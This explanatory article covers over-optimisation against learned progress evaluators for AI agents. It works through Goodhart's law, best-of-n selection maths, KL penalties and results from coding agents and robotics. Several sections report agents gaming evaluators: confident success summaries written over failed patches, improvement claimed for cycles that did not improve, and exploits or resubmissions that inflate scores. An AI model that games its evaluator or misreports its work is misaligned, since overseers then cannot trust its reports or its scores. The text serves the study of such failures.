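# Over-optimisation against a learned progress evaluator: when an agent's score rises without real progress

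## The agent, the evaluator and the score

A progress evaluator is a trained model that reads an agent's work or current situation and returns a score for how far the task has advanced. The agent is usually a system built on a large language model, and it carries out a task through a sequence of actions, such as opening files, running commands or sending messages. Researchers call this sequence a trajectory. Many tasks have no easy and exact measure of progress, so developers train a second model to estimate it and use the estimate to steer the agent. *E-valuator* (2025) gives the usual interpretation of such scores, which is that they are a proxy for the probability that the trajectory will end in a correct output.

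The evaluator's estimate contains errors, which matter more when developers use the score to train or select the agent. The agent can then score higher by producing the kind of work that the evaluator overrates, without making progress on the task. Economists have known a version of this problem as Goodhart's law since the 1970s. Machine learning researchers usually call it reward hacking or over-optimisation.

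### The loop, with a program to repair

The agent acts, and the evaluator reads the result and returns a score. The agent is then changed in some way so that its later work will score higher, and the cycle repeats.

Suppose a user reports a bug in a program and an agent has to fix it. The agent reads the code, edits it, runs it and submits a patch, which is a set of changes to the source files. As it works, it produces a work log of its reasoning, its commands and their output. The evaluator reads the log and returns a number from 0 to 1.

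Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *R2E-Gym*, built an evaluator of this kind. They took a language model with 14 billion parameters and trained it on correct and incorrect repair attempts to answer YES or NO to the question of whether an attempt was correct. It reads the task description and the final patch along with the log. The score is

P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)),

so an attempt for which the model gives YES a probability of 0.6 and NO a probability of 0.2 scores 0.75. Nothing in this calculation runs the repaired program.

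Suppose the bug makes a calendar function crash on 29 February. The agent first edits the wrong file, the log shows the same crash, and the evaluator returns a score of 0.35 (the scores here are invented). On its next attempt, the agent finds and fixes the faulty line. The log now shows the function returning the right date, and the score rises to 0.80. This rise reflects real progress because the program now works.

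On the second attempt, the agent could instead have left its wrong edit in place and ended the log with a confident summary stating that it had reproduced the bug, fixed the cause and checked the edge cases. The evaluator would again have returned 0.80, but the program would still have crashed on 29 February.

Jain and colleagues found a real case much like this one in a repair task from the mathematics library SymPy, where their evaluator passed an incorrect attempt. The two passages of the input that received the most attention from the model were those in which the agent said that the fix worked and that it had handled the edge cases.

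Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured the effect of wording on a larger scale, in simulated customer service. The evaluators were language-model judges, which are general language models that a developer prompts to grade another system's work. Three of them rated conversations with confident closing language ("successfully", "has been processed") as 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than conversations in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of what had happened in the underlying database. These were different conversations, so something besides the wording could explain part of the gap. In a preliminary test closer to the repair example, Advani took failures the agent had admitted and rewrote the closing messages in a confident style. The verdict flipped in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

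An evaluator could not solve this by marking down every log that contains a false statement. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) examined the claims that coding agents made as they worked and found at least one faulty claim in 205 of the 212 attempts that solved their task. Often the agent recovered from the mistake later, or the patch did not depend on it. The agent's own verdict is not much help either. In a small pilot for *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, Park and Choi (2026) ran an agent through 54 cycles of work. It claimed an improvement in all 54, but in 56% of them the measured outcome stayed level or got worse.

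### Two ways for the agent to change

Reinforcement learning changes the policy, the rule the agent uses to choose actions. The policy is usually a neural network, and the numbers inside it are called weights. A training program runs the agent on many tasks, treats the score as a reward, and adjusts the weights to make actions that led to high scores more likely. If confident summaries tend to raise the score, training makes them more likely on every later bug, including bugs the agent has failed to fix.

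Search and selection do not change the weights. The simplest form is best-of-n, in which the agent produces n attempts and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Jain and colleagues did this with 26 attempts at each of a set of real bug reports. A single attempt succeeded 34.4% of the time, while the highest-scoring attempt was correct on 42.8% of the problems. Selecting by score therefore helped, but the result was well below the 64.4% of problems on which at least one attempt was correct. A version of the evaluator that saw only the patch, without the log, picked a correct attempt on 37.6%. The log therefore seems to contain useful evidence about the patch, which is a reason to keep showing it to the evaluator despite the confident summaries.

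A system can also keep the weights fixed and revise the agent's instructions, retaining whichever revision scores best. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes a production system in which one such revision raised a judge's approval rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new instructions used vocabulary that the judge favoured. The system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Wahi treats revised instructions as a separate category from best-of-n because a misleading instruction affects every later answer, whereas a misleading choice among 26 attempts affects only one.

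### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. The money supply can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far moved most steadily with national income. Early research was encouraging. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), the economist Charles Goodhart and his co-author Crockett had found quite a stable relationship in 1970.

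By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, as Goodhart recounts in an encyclopedia entry, *Goodhart's law* (reposted 2018). The oil shock and the inflation of 1973 and 1974 could be expected to weaken them all somewhat, but Goodhart noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a throwaway joke and, by his own account, had only limited observation to support it.

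Most people know a shorter wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." It comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, makes explicit that the law concerns real regularities that depended on the institutions in force when the statisticians collected their data, rather than spurious correlations. The short version omits this. A work log can contain a regularity of this kind. Before anyone optimises against the evaluator, a confident summary may well accompany a working patch, because the agent mostly writes such summaries after the tests pass. Once the summary earns reward by itself, the agent writes it whether or not the tests pass.

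In Goodhart's own explanation, people subject to a target have an incentive to meet it and adjust their behaviour accordingly. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) later applied the same reasoning to models that score people, for consumer credit among other uses, and considered the costs that arise when people manipulate the models' inputs. An agent loop can go wrong without any such motive. Wahi points out that keeping only high-scoring outputs can concentrate a system on the evaluator's mistakes, even if nothing in the system represents those mistakes. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* (2026), which presents a 35-billion-parameter model for office work, is consistent with this. It attributes most of the observed reward hacking to exploitable defects in the task data and grading set-up rather than to strategic deception by the model.

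### Proxy score and true progress

True progress is how far the task has advanced by the standard the designers care about. For the calendar bug, that standard is whether the program now does what its users need. The proxy score is the evaluator's number, which the loop uses in place of true progress. Wahi writes J(π) for the average true reward of a policy π across tasks and Ĵ(π) for its average proxy score. Only Ĵ is directly available. Estimating J requires independent tests or an expert's judgement, which are also imperfect.

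Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. *Occamy-1.0* excludes ordinary errors unless the agent uses them to influence the evaluation. For example, an agent that submits a wrong patch has made a mistake if it reports its work honestly in the log, but it may be reward hacking if it claims success there.

Over-optimisation describes a course of events. It means pursuing the proxy score beyond the point where true progress stops rising or begins to fall. Wahi's test for the falling case compares one stage of optimisation, t, with the next:

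Ĵ(π_{t+1}) > Ĵ(π_t) while J(π_{t+1}) < J(π_t).

Reward hacking can occur without this pattern. An exploit may be present from the start, or it may raise the score without changing the quality of the work. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) draw the same distinction in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, using "Goodharting" only for cases where optimisation first improves true performance and then reduces it. They tested for this pattern in small simulated environments, pairing a randomly drawn true reward with proxies at varying distances from it. True performance rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. This figure depends on how they drew the rewards and doesn't indicate how often deployed agents go wrong, but the experiments show that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce the pattern.

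Results for coding agents are similarly mixed. *SpecBench* (2026) includes a study in which agents repeatedly optimised code against public tests while the researchers held back a separate set of real tasks. On KernelBench, a collection of programs for graphics processors, 73.8% of the optimisations raised the public score without any gain on the real tasks. On ALE-Bench, which consists of algorithmic problems, 46.8% did. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that reward hacking fell across successive versions of a research agent, from 55% for the first version to 39% and then 32% for later ones, on graphics-processor tasks outside the selection benchmark. A search procedure chose the later versions by a numeric grade, which might have been expected to favour versions that inflate their grades. The measurements do not identify which changes to the agent caused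 the fall.

### Inaccurate from the start, or inaccurate through optimisation

An evaluator can be wrong without doing any harm. If it adds 0.1 to the correct score for every attempt, the attempts stay in the right order and the best one still scores highest. Wahi uses a constant error like this to show that whether errors do harm depends on how they relate to the behaviour that optimisation favours.

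Wahi illustrates the difference with a worked example in which two evaluators score an agent's outputs. The agent can produce five outputs, some far more often than others.

| Output | How often the agent produces it | True reward | Score from evaluator A | Score from evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
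| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Evaluator B is inaccurate before any optimisation begins. It gives 0.90 to a worthless output that the agent produces half the time, so the average score is 0.75 while the average true reward is 0.31. Anyone who checked a handful of outputs by hand would notice the error.

Evaluator A also looks excellent by this check. Its average score is 0.30, almost exactly the true figure, because its large errors fall on outputs d and e, which together make up only 4% of what the agent produces. If the system instead generates many outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the true reward at first rises to about 0.68, as good outputs displace worthless ones. With more candidates, output e appears in nearly every batch and is selected each time, so the average score approaches 1.00 while the true reward falls to 0.10. This happens without any change in the evaluator,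 because selecting for high scores favours the outputs it overrates.

Wahi separates the two kinds of error by taking the gap between average score and average true reward, g(π) = Ĵ(π) − J(π), and subtracting the gap under the starting policy π₀. The difference, g(π) − g(π₀), is the part of the gap that optimisation added. Evaluators A and B both end with a gap of 0.9, but optimisation added nearly all of it for A and about half for B. The subtraction makes sense only when score and true reward share a scale, as they do in this example.

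### Bounding and caching

Two simple safeguards act on the score without changing the evaluator. Bounding caps a score, or a total of scores, at a fixed limit, and is meant to prevent an evaluator error from producing an unlimited reward. Caching stores the evaluator's score for an input and returns it when the same input is submitted again. This is meant to prevent an agent from gaining by resubmitting the same work until it gets a lucky score.

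## How progress evaluators are built and where they err

The evaluator in the repair example learned from finished attempts labelled correct or incorrect. Labels for partial progress are harder to get, because no test can show that a task is 60% done. Developers therefore train evaluators on substitutes for progress, or derive a score without training an evaluator. The errors depend on the method they use.

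Much of the recent work comes from robotics, where the evaluator reads camera images. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and explains why progress is harder to judge than success. A success detector only has to recognise the finished state, while a progress evaluator has to judge how far the task has got, and the same image can indicate different amounts of progress depending on what came before. If a robot has to pick up several objects, for example, the first and second pick-ups may look nearly identical.

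### Position in time within a demonstration

The easiest way to label progress is by elapsed time, which requires no human annotation. In a video of a robot completing a task, the developer assumes that later frames show more progress, so a frame 40% of the way through gets the label 0.4.

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator this way from 24 collections of robot and human recordings. They took 11 evenly spaced frames from each episode and trained a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, to predict each frame's position in the episode. The model reads the current frame and the task description, sometimes with the first frame for comparison, and returns one of eleven values from 0 to 1. On held-out videos, it returned the exact label 13.9% of the time, compared with about 9% for random guessing, and came within 0.2 of the label 50.6%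 of the time.

Some of this disagreement may come from the labels. Time passes without progress when a robot waits, searches or fails to grip something. Successful demonstrations also contain few setbacks, so the evaluator has few chances to learn what lost progress looks like. Some developers create examples of setbacks by playing the videos backwards. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, object that reversed footage can be physically implausible and may not resemble real mistakes. For example, a dropped parcel falls and bounces, but a reversed pick-up shows the gripper setting it down neatly.

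They also explain that an evaluator can misjudge progress when two stages of a task look alike. If one stage corresponds to progress of 0.2 and the other to 0.8, and both are equally common, an evaluator trained to minimise squared error will return about 0.5 for both, which is wrong each time. Their own dataset marks the stages of each task and the frames in which the robot makes a mistake, so the training target can fall during the mistake and rise again during recovery. However, such examples are scarce, with only 18 marked mistakes in the 1,953 recordings of parcel handling.

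### Chance of success from sampled continuations

For mathematical problems with known answers, developers can estimate how promising a partial solution is by stopping it after some step and having a language model, the completer, finish it N times. If M of the continuations reach the correct answer, the step gets the label M/N. A process reward model, which scores each step and not only the final answer, then learns to predict this label from the problem and the steps so far, returning a number between 0 and 1. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) attributes the labelling method to several related projects from 2024, including Math-Shepherd.

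Labels based on few continuations are noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5 and N is 8, about 29% of labels will be off by at least 0.25. More continuations make the estimate more accurate, as *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) notes, but each one requires more computation. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) warns that standard training treats M/N, the fraction of continuations that succeed, as if it were the true chance, so the model may learn sampling noise. It proposes training on the count of M successes in N trials instead, which preserves information about the label's uncertainty.

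Another error remains no matter how many continuations the developer samples. *SCAN* (2025) points out that the label measures the completer's chance of reaching the answer, not whether the step is correct. These may differ when a strong completer repairs a wrong step or a weak one fails after a correct step.

Some developers use a yes-or-no label instead, and count a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) calls this hard estimation. If the completer recovers from a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the step has a 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%, chance of being labelled "correct" with 8 continuations. With 32 continuations the chance is 97%, so extra sampling makes the label for this step less accurate.

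The method also works poorly for agents that act in the world. An agent can't unsend an email and can't always restore a deleted file, as Oh, Li and colleagues (2026) observe in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*. Developers therefore often can't restart it repeatedly from the same point.

### Share of subgoals that a judge marks as done

If a task divides into parts, a developer can list them and have a language-model judge check each one. Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, did this to compare agents that use software tools on a simulated user's behalf. Their subgoals are short notes such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The judge reads the task, one note and the log of the conversation, and returns 1 if the agent achieved the subgoal and 0 if it did not. For n subgoals,

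progress = (1/n) × (sum of the judge's n verdicts),

so an agent that has achieved three of five subgoals scores 0.6. The judge was GPT-4.1, used without further training, and the notes take the place of a training target.

A judge may return different verdicts on the same log, so Chong and colleagues ran it several times and took the majority. On one flight-booking task, they examined 20 attempts by the same agent, and the judge's verdicts varied much between runs on only two of them. But taking a majority does not remove a mistake that the judge makes every time, such as the preference for confident closing messages that Advani measured.

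The formula adds its own errors. It weights all subgoals equally, so an agent can score 0.6 by finishing three easy subgoals out of five without attempting the step on which the whole task depends. For a related measure of how early an agent makes progress, Chong and colleagues also assume that an agent cannot undo a completed subgoal, so one that books a seat and later cancels it by mistake keeps the credit.

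### The ratio between a trained policy and its reference

Reinforcement learning starts from one policy, the reference, and produces another. Oh and colleagues use the difference between the two as a score, which they call progress advantage. It requires no separate evaluator. For an action a in situation s,

A(s, a) = β log [π\*(a | s) / π_ref(a | s)],

where π\* is the trained policy, π_ref is the reference and β is a positive constant. In a language model each action is a token, meaning a word or part of a word. If training raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.4, the logarithm is 1.39. If training lowered it to 0.05, the logarithm is −0.69. The developer then combines the token scores into a score for a step or a whole attempt.

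The formula follows from a common training objective. This objective adds up the rewards and subtracts a penalty, weighted by β, for moving away from the reference. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ. The policy that maximises this objective gives each action the probability

π\*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) × exp(A(s, a)/β).

Here A is the advantage, or how much better the action is than the situation's overall value. Solving for A gives the score.

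Oh and colleagues had agents make eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks and used the score to choose one. With a Gemma 4 model, the chosen attempts had an average success rate of 38.8%, compared with 33.1% for the average attempt. With a Qwen3.5 model, the rates were 62.1% and 54.7%. They picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates these figures, but a single fixed rule also outperformed the other scoring methods they tried.

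The derivation assumes that training reached the optimum and that the developer has the true reference. Companies seldom release intermediate versions of their models, so the reference is often a substitute. Oh and colleagues measured the effect of this substitution in Sokoban, a puzzle game, using a policy they had trained themselves. With the true reference, selecting by score found a successful attempt out of 128 for every one of 64 starting positions. With a related base model as the reference, it beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points.

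Even an exact score has the faults of the reward used in training. If that reward was higher for confident summaries, the score will be too. The score also compares actions within a situation, so a sensible step in a hopeless attempt can score highly even though the task is no nearer completion.

### Progress functions written by a language model

In a simulator, a program can read the positions and angles of objects directly. In *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions*, Sarukkai, Shacklett and colleagues have a language model write a function that turns these readings into a measure of progress for each subtask. When two robot hands have to grip a cup and turn it, one number tracks the grip and another tracks the rotation. The language model writes the function from a description of the task and the available readings, without labelled examples.

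Adding these numbers together would give a simple reward, but small mistakes in such rewards often prevent an agent from learning. Sarukkai and colleagues instead use the numbers to count how often the agent has reached each kind of state, and they reward rare ones. Across 20 two-handed tasks, this method performed 4% better than Eureka, an earlier system in which a language model writes the whole reward. It also needed only a twentieth as many candidate functions, but a rare state represents progress only if the function measures the right things.

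*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines reward code that a language model wrote for small grid worlds and finds two recurring mistakes. In some cases the code repeatedly gave a bonus that the agent should have earned only once, so the agent could collect reward without finishing the task. In others the code misread information from the simulator. On a lava-avoidance task, agents succeeded 38.2% of the time with the model's first draft and 64.4% of the time with no added reward, though results varied widely between runs.

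They then ran short training sessions, checked the results for signs of known mistakes, and had the model revise its code up to three times. Success on the lava task rose to 54.4%, still below the rate with no added reward. Success on a task with a key and a corridor rose from 31.2% to 86.7%. Much of the benefit seems to come from telling the model about common mistakes, since giving it a fixed list of them recovered a large part of the gain.

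### Noise, bias and unfamiliar situations

These designs produce three kinds of error. Random noise makes scores vary when the same work is scored again, as when a judge gives two different verdicts on the same log. Consistent bias makes the evaluator score a certain kind of work too high or too low every time. Failure on unfamiliar situations occurs when the agent produces work unlike anything in the training data, so training has not corrected how the evaluator scores it.

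For a piece of work x, the score can be written as

score(x) = true progress(x) + b(x) + ε,

where b(x) is the bias for that work and ε is noise that averages to zero. A training run scores thousands of attempts. The noise may favour confident summaries in one batch and plain ones in the next, so much of its effect cancels out. A bias towards confident summaries pushes the policy in the same direction each time, and an optimiser can exploit it repeatedly.

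Evaluators also make errors of this kind in unfamiliar situations. If the agent happens to produce a strange output that scores highly, training makes that output more common, and the score stays high as long as nobody changes the evaluator. The developer may have no warning, because the evaluator's accuracy on ordinary work is a poor guide to how it scores strange work.

Agents can exploit noise too. If a process reward model memorises random errors in its training labels, it will repeat those errors whenever it scores the same step. An agent can also resubmit the same work until it gets a lucky score, which caching scores is meant to prevent.

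A consistent error can do harm even if it doesn't give bad work the highest score. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of three, using scores from the published evaluator Robometer as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but failures in which the robot opened the wrong drawer also rose, by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of task completion, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6.

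In the untrained robot's attempts, Robometer scored the wrong drawer no higher on average than the right one, but well above the many attempts in which the robot achieved almost nothing. Training replaced those attempts with both outcomes. Luo and colleagues conclude that an outcome becomes more common when it scores above the outcomes it can replace. They used this rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements in a block-stacking task would go wrong. Training raised the rate of stacking the wrong cube from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and did not increase it in the other two.

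The drawer result also held on a physical robot arm. The original policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials. This rose to 24.2% after training on Robometer's scores and to 10.0% after training on the completion signal. An ordinary accuracy check would have missed the problem, because Robometer ranked a success above a failure about 85% of the time when both came from the original simulated policy. When the failure was a wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to chance.

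### Robots trained on progress scores

Wu and colleagues tested progress scores on four tasks with physical robots. They first recorded 60 attempts, or rollouts, at each task by a policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Two evaluators scored the same rollouts: the original vision-language model, with no training on progress, and the version tuned on video positions. For each evaluator, they repeated high-scoring rollouts in the training data, cut others short soon after their highest score, and discarded low-scoring ones. They then trained the policy to imitate the resulting data and tested it 60 times per task.

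| Task | Original policy | Trained with untuned evaluator | Trained with tuned evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack a can on a cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The untuned evaluator's scores reduced success by 11.6 points on the can task and 28.4 points on the drawer task, but improved it on the giraffe and tissue tasks. With 60 trials each, the changes on the can and giraffe tasks could be chance, but those on the drawer and tissue tasks are too large for that. The tuned evaluator helped on all four tasks, even though it had rarely matched the exact time labels. This is possible because choosing among rollouts requires only that the better ones tend to score higher.

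The experiment did not include a policy trained on all the rollouts without scores, so it can't show how much of the damage came from bad scoring. Hu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ARS*, ran that comparison on a different task, fastening three screws on a washing machine with a robot. Training on demonstrations alone gave 58.0% success. Adding every rollout reduced this to 50.5%, while adding only the parts of rollouts that their evaluator selected raised it to 72.0%. Each figure comes from one training run and 200 trials.

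Hu and colleagues' evaluator, ARS, uses two instances of a general vision-language model. One proposes a timeline of events in the video, and the other checks the timeline against the images before assigning progress. They compared ARS with other evaluators on 500 simulated videos of a robot moving one of two objects. They paired each video with the correct instruction and with an instruction to move the other object, which the robot never approached, so true progress under the wrong instruction was zero throughout.

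Several evaluators credited progress even when given the wrong instruction. R²VLM's average peak score under the wrong instruction was higher than its average final score under the correct one. Robometer ordered the frames of correctly labelled videos almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.983, but under the wrong instruction its score rose for 76% of the running time. ARS had a similar rank correlation, 0.995, but credited false progress for only about 8% of the time. A test of frame order does not reveal this error, because an evaluator can pass it by following the robot's movements and ignoring the instruction.

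An evaluator that rejects most false progress can still be poor at selecting training data. The evaluator from *Large Reward Models* credited false progress only 11% of the time. But when Hu and colleagues used its progress scores to select training data for a set of long simulated tasks, the scores often stayed level, so the selection kept only 13.7% of the data. The resulting policy succeeded 38.6% of the time, compared with 44.2% for a policy trained on all the data and 57.9% for one trained on data selected with ARS.

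*RoboStep* (Zhang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single progress score with a series of narrower questions. A language model divides the task into steps and writes reward code for each, and a vision-language model checks whether the current step is complete. When the check passes, the robot receives a one-time bonus and the reward for the next step takes over. Across 75 simulated tasks, policies trained this way succeeded 49.0% of the time, compared with 4.4% to 11.8% for policies trained on global progress scores from five other evaluators. Four of those five did worse than a reward given only for finishing the task, which led to 8.8% success.

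RoboStep has advantages in this comparison besides the narrower question. Its reward code reads the simulator's state, and its policy receives the number of the current step. In a separate test on some of the tasks, which used fixed rules to check completion, the researchers switched on the rewards for all steps at once. Success was still 42.8%, compared with 67.8% when the rewards were switched on one at a time. The reward code and the step number may therefore explain a good part of RoboStep's lead.

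Checks of this kind can accept an unfinished step or reject a finished one. In the *RoboStep* experiments, Zhang and colleagues introduced both errors artificially. The success rate was 94.0% without errors, 66.0% when the check rejected 30% of finished steps, and 21.8% when it accepted 30% of unfinished ones. After a false rejection, the check can run again, but a false acceptance gives the robot the bonus and moves it on to a step it is not ready for.

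The more often a model checks progress, the more chances it has to accept an unfinished step of the task by mistake. On one group of tasks, policies succeeded 31.4% of the time when the model checked every 128 simulation steps, but only 12.7% when it checked every 16. If each check has a 5% chance of wrongly accepting an unfinished step, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in 20 checks is 64%.

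## Why choosing high scores also chooses evaluator errors

An attempt can score highly because the work is good or because the evaluator overrates it, and the highest scorer out of many attempts usually owes something to both. To separate the two, write the score as

S = V + E,

where V is true progress and E is the evaluator's error, with bias and noise taken together. Zero marks the average on each scale, so a negative V means that an attempt is worse than average.

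### Independent errors

Suppose first that V and E are independent and that each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0. Among attempts with a given score S, the expected true progress is

expected V given S = S × var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)).

To derive this, call the fraction k and let R = V − kS. The covariance of R with S is cov(V, S) − k var(S). Because V and E are independent, cov(V, S) = var(V) and var(S) = var(V) + var(E), so the covariance of R with S is var(V) − k(var(V) + var(E)), which is zero. R and S are both weighted sums of the independent normal variables V and E, so zero covariance means they are independent. The average of R is therefore 0 at every score, and the expected V is kS.

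If true progress V and evaluator error E have the same variance, k is one half. An attempt that scores 4 then has an expected true progress of 2, and the other 2 points are expected error. If E has three times the variance of V, k falls to a quarter and the expected true progress falls to 1.

In either case, a higher score still means more expected progress, so choosing the highest scorer remains the right thing to do. A developer who reads the score as progress will overestimate how much there is, and the overestimate will grow as selection gets stronger. True progress falls only if the errors behave differently.

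### One exploit in a thousand

Let V and E both have variance 1, as before, but let one output in 1,000 be an exploit with S = 10 and V = −1. The system selects by best-of-n.

If the batch contains no exploit, the normal calculation applies. The score has variance 2, so the best of n ordinary scores is on average √2 × m(n), where m(n) is the expected largest of n draws from a normal distribution with variance 1. Half of that score is progress, which gives an expected V of m(n)/√2. If the batch contains at least one exploit, the exploit wins, because an ordinary output has less than one chance in a trillion of scoring above 10. The chance of no exploit is 0.999ⁿ, so

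expected V = 0.999ⁿ × m(n)/√2 − (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

The values of m(n) for 10, 100 and 1,000 are about 1.54, 2.51 and 3.24.

| Outputs to choose from | Expected V if none is an exploit | Chance of at least one exploit | Expected V overall | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 1.07 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 1.51 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | 0.21 | 8.0 |

For 1,000 outputs, for example, expected progress is 0.368 × 2.29 − 0.632 = 0.21. Expected progress peaks at a little under 100 outputs, while the expected score keeps rising as the number of outputs grows. At about 1,200 outputs, expected progress is back to zero, the same as picking an output at random, and at 5,000 it is −0.98.

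The exploit is also hard to notice in advance. It lowers the correlation between score and true progress only from 0.71 to 0.68, and a developer who checks 200 random outputs by hand has an 82% chance of seeing no exploit. Capping S would reduce the exploit's very high score, but the problem would remain if the exploit still ranked first.

Both calculations assume that each output gets one score. If the agent can have the same work graded repeatedly, V stays fixed, so the agent selects only on the noise in E.

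### Four variants of Goodhart's law

David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant divided Goodhart's law into four variants in 2018, and the two calculations above correspond to the first two. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) briefly defines all four, and *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, discusses some of them at more length.

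Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In a progress evaluator, it occurs when errors are independent and normal, and the best-scoring attempt is good but less good than its score. *Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest form of Goodhart to beat, because Bayes' rule gives the correction. Multiplying every score by the same factor k does not change which attempt comes first, so the correction affects selection only when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose true progress V has mean 0 and variance 1. An attempt with a vague log scores 3 and has an error variance of 4, while one with a detailed log scores 2 and has an error variance of 0.5. Their expected progress is 3/5 = 0.6 and 2/1.5 = 1.33, so the system should keep the second.

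In extremal Goodhart, optimisation goes outside the range in which the correlation held. An evaluator might learn from patches of 10 to 100 lines, where patches with more checks for unusual inputs tended to be more complete. A patch with 5,000 lines of such checks is far outside that range, and the training data doesn't determine its score. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between these two variants to that between interpolation and extrapolation. It describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply and with little warning as a system becomes more powerful. The exploit in the table is an example of extremal Goodhart.

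Causal Goodhart occurs when a proxy is correlated with the goal but does not cause it, so raising the proxy does not advance the goal. For example, successful repair attempts may contain many test runs because the agent tests finished work thoroughly before submitting it. If the evaluator has learned to reward test runs, an agent can raise its score by running the same tests ten times without improving the patch. More data of the same sort would not help, because the correlation in the data is real.

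Of the four Goodhart variants, only the adversarial one requires someone to game the proxy deliberately. In the repair example, that would be an agent that works out how the evaluator grades and writes its log to score well.

The variants overlap in practice, since an agent may find a causal error by chance and later learn to use it deliberately. Distinguishing them still helps in choosing a remedy, because a Bayesian correction that handles independent noise has no effect on an agent that changes its behaviour in response to the correction.

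### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Developers commonly hope to limit this damage with a KL penalty of strength β, which keeps the agent close to its original behaviour, where the evaluator should be fairly accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) found in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger.

The distribution of a random variable E is heavy-tailed if the chance that E exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Formally, e^(ax) × P(E > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every a > 0. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

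For heavy-tailed scores, Kwa and colleagues proved that a policy can have an arbitrarily high expected score while its KL divergence is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and raising the total probability of all outputs scoring above t to c/t, for some constant c. These outputs add at least c to the average score, since each scores more than t. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) × log(1/P(S > t)). With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence approaches zero as t rises.

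If c = 10 and the tail follows P(S > t) = 1/t³, then at t = 1,000 the policy must raise the probability of extreme outputs from one in a billion to 1%, which requires a KL divergence of about 0.15. At t = 1,000,000, the required divergence falls to about 0.0003, and the average score still rises by at least 10. With an exponential tail, P(S > t) = e^(−t), the divergence would be about 10 at both thresholds.

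Because the new policy behaves like the old one nearly all the time, its average true progress, V, cannot be much higher if V is light-tailed. The score therefore rises sharply while the work stays about as good as it was before training, which is what the paper's title refers to. This result holds even if V and E are not independent, but it assumes that each action leads to a fixed next state and that the score depends only on the final state. A language model writing text meets these conditions because each token extends the text. The theorem as stated doesn't cover an agent whose commands can return different results on different days.

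The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the KL divergence is more likely to grow than to vanish. They worry more about the common practice of holding the divergence at a set level during training. In their informal model, the agent can adjust the quality of its ordinary work, how often it cheats and how extreme the cheating is. Once the score is high, the agent can make its cheating more extreme only by lowering quality or cheating less often, and lowering quality reduces the score less.

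The theoretical result for light-tailed errors is reassuring. If V and E are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the score varies continuously, then the expected V of the optimal policy grows without bound as β goes to zero. But progress on a task usually does have an upper limit, reached when the task is finished.

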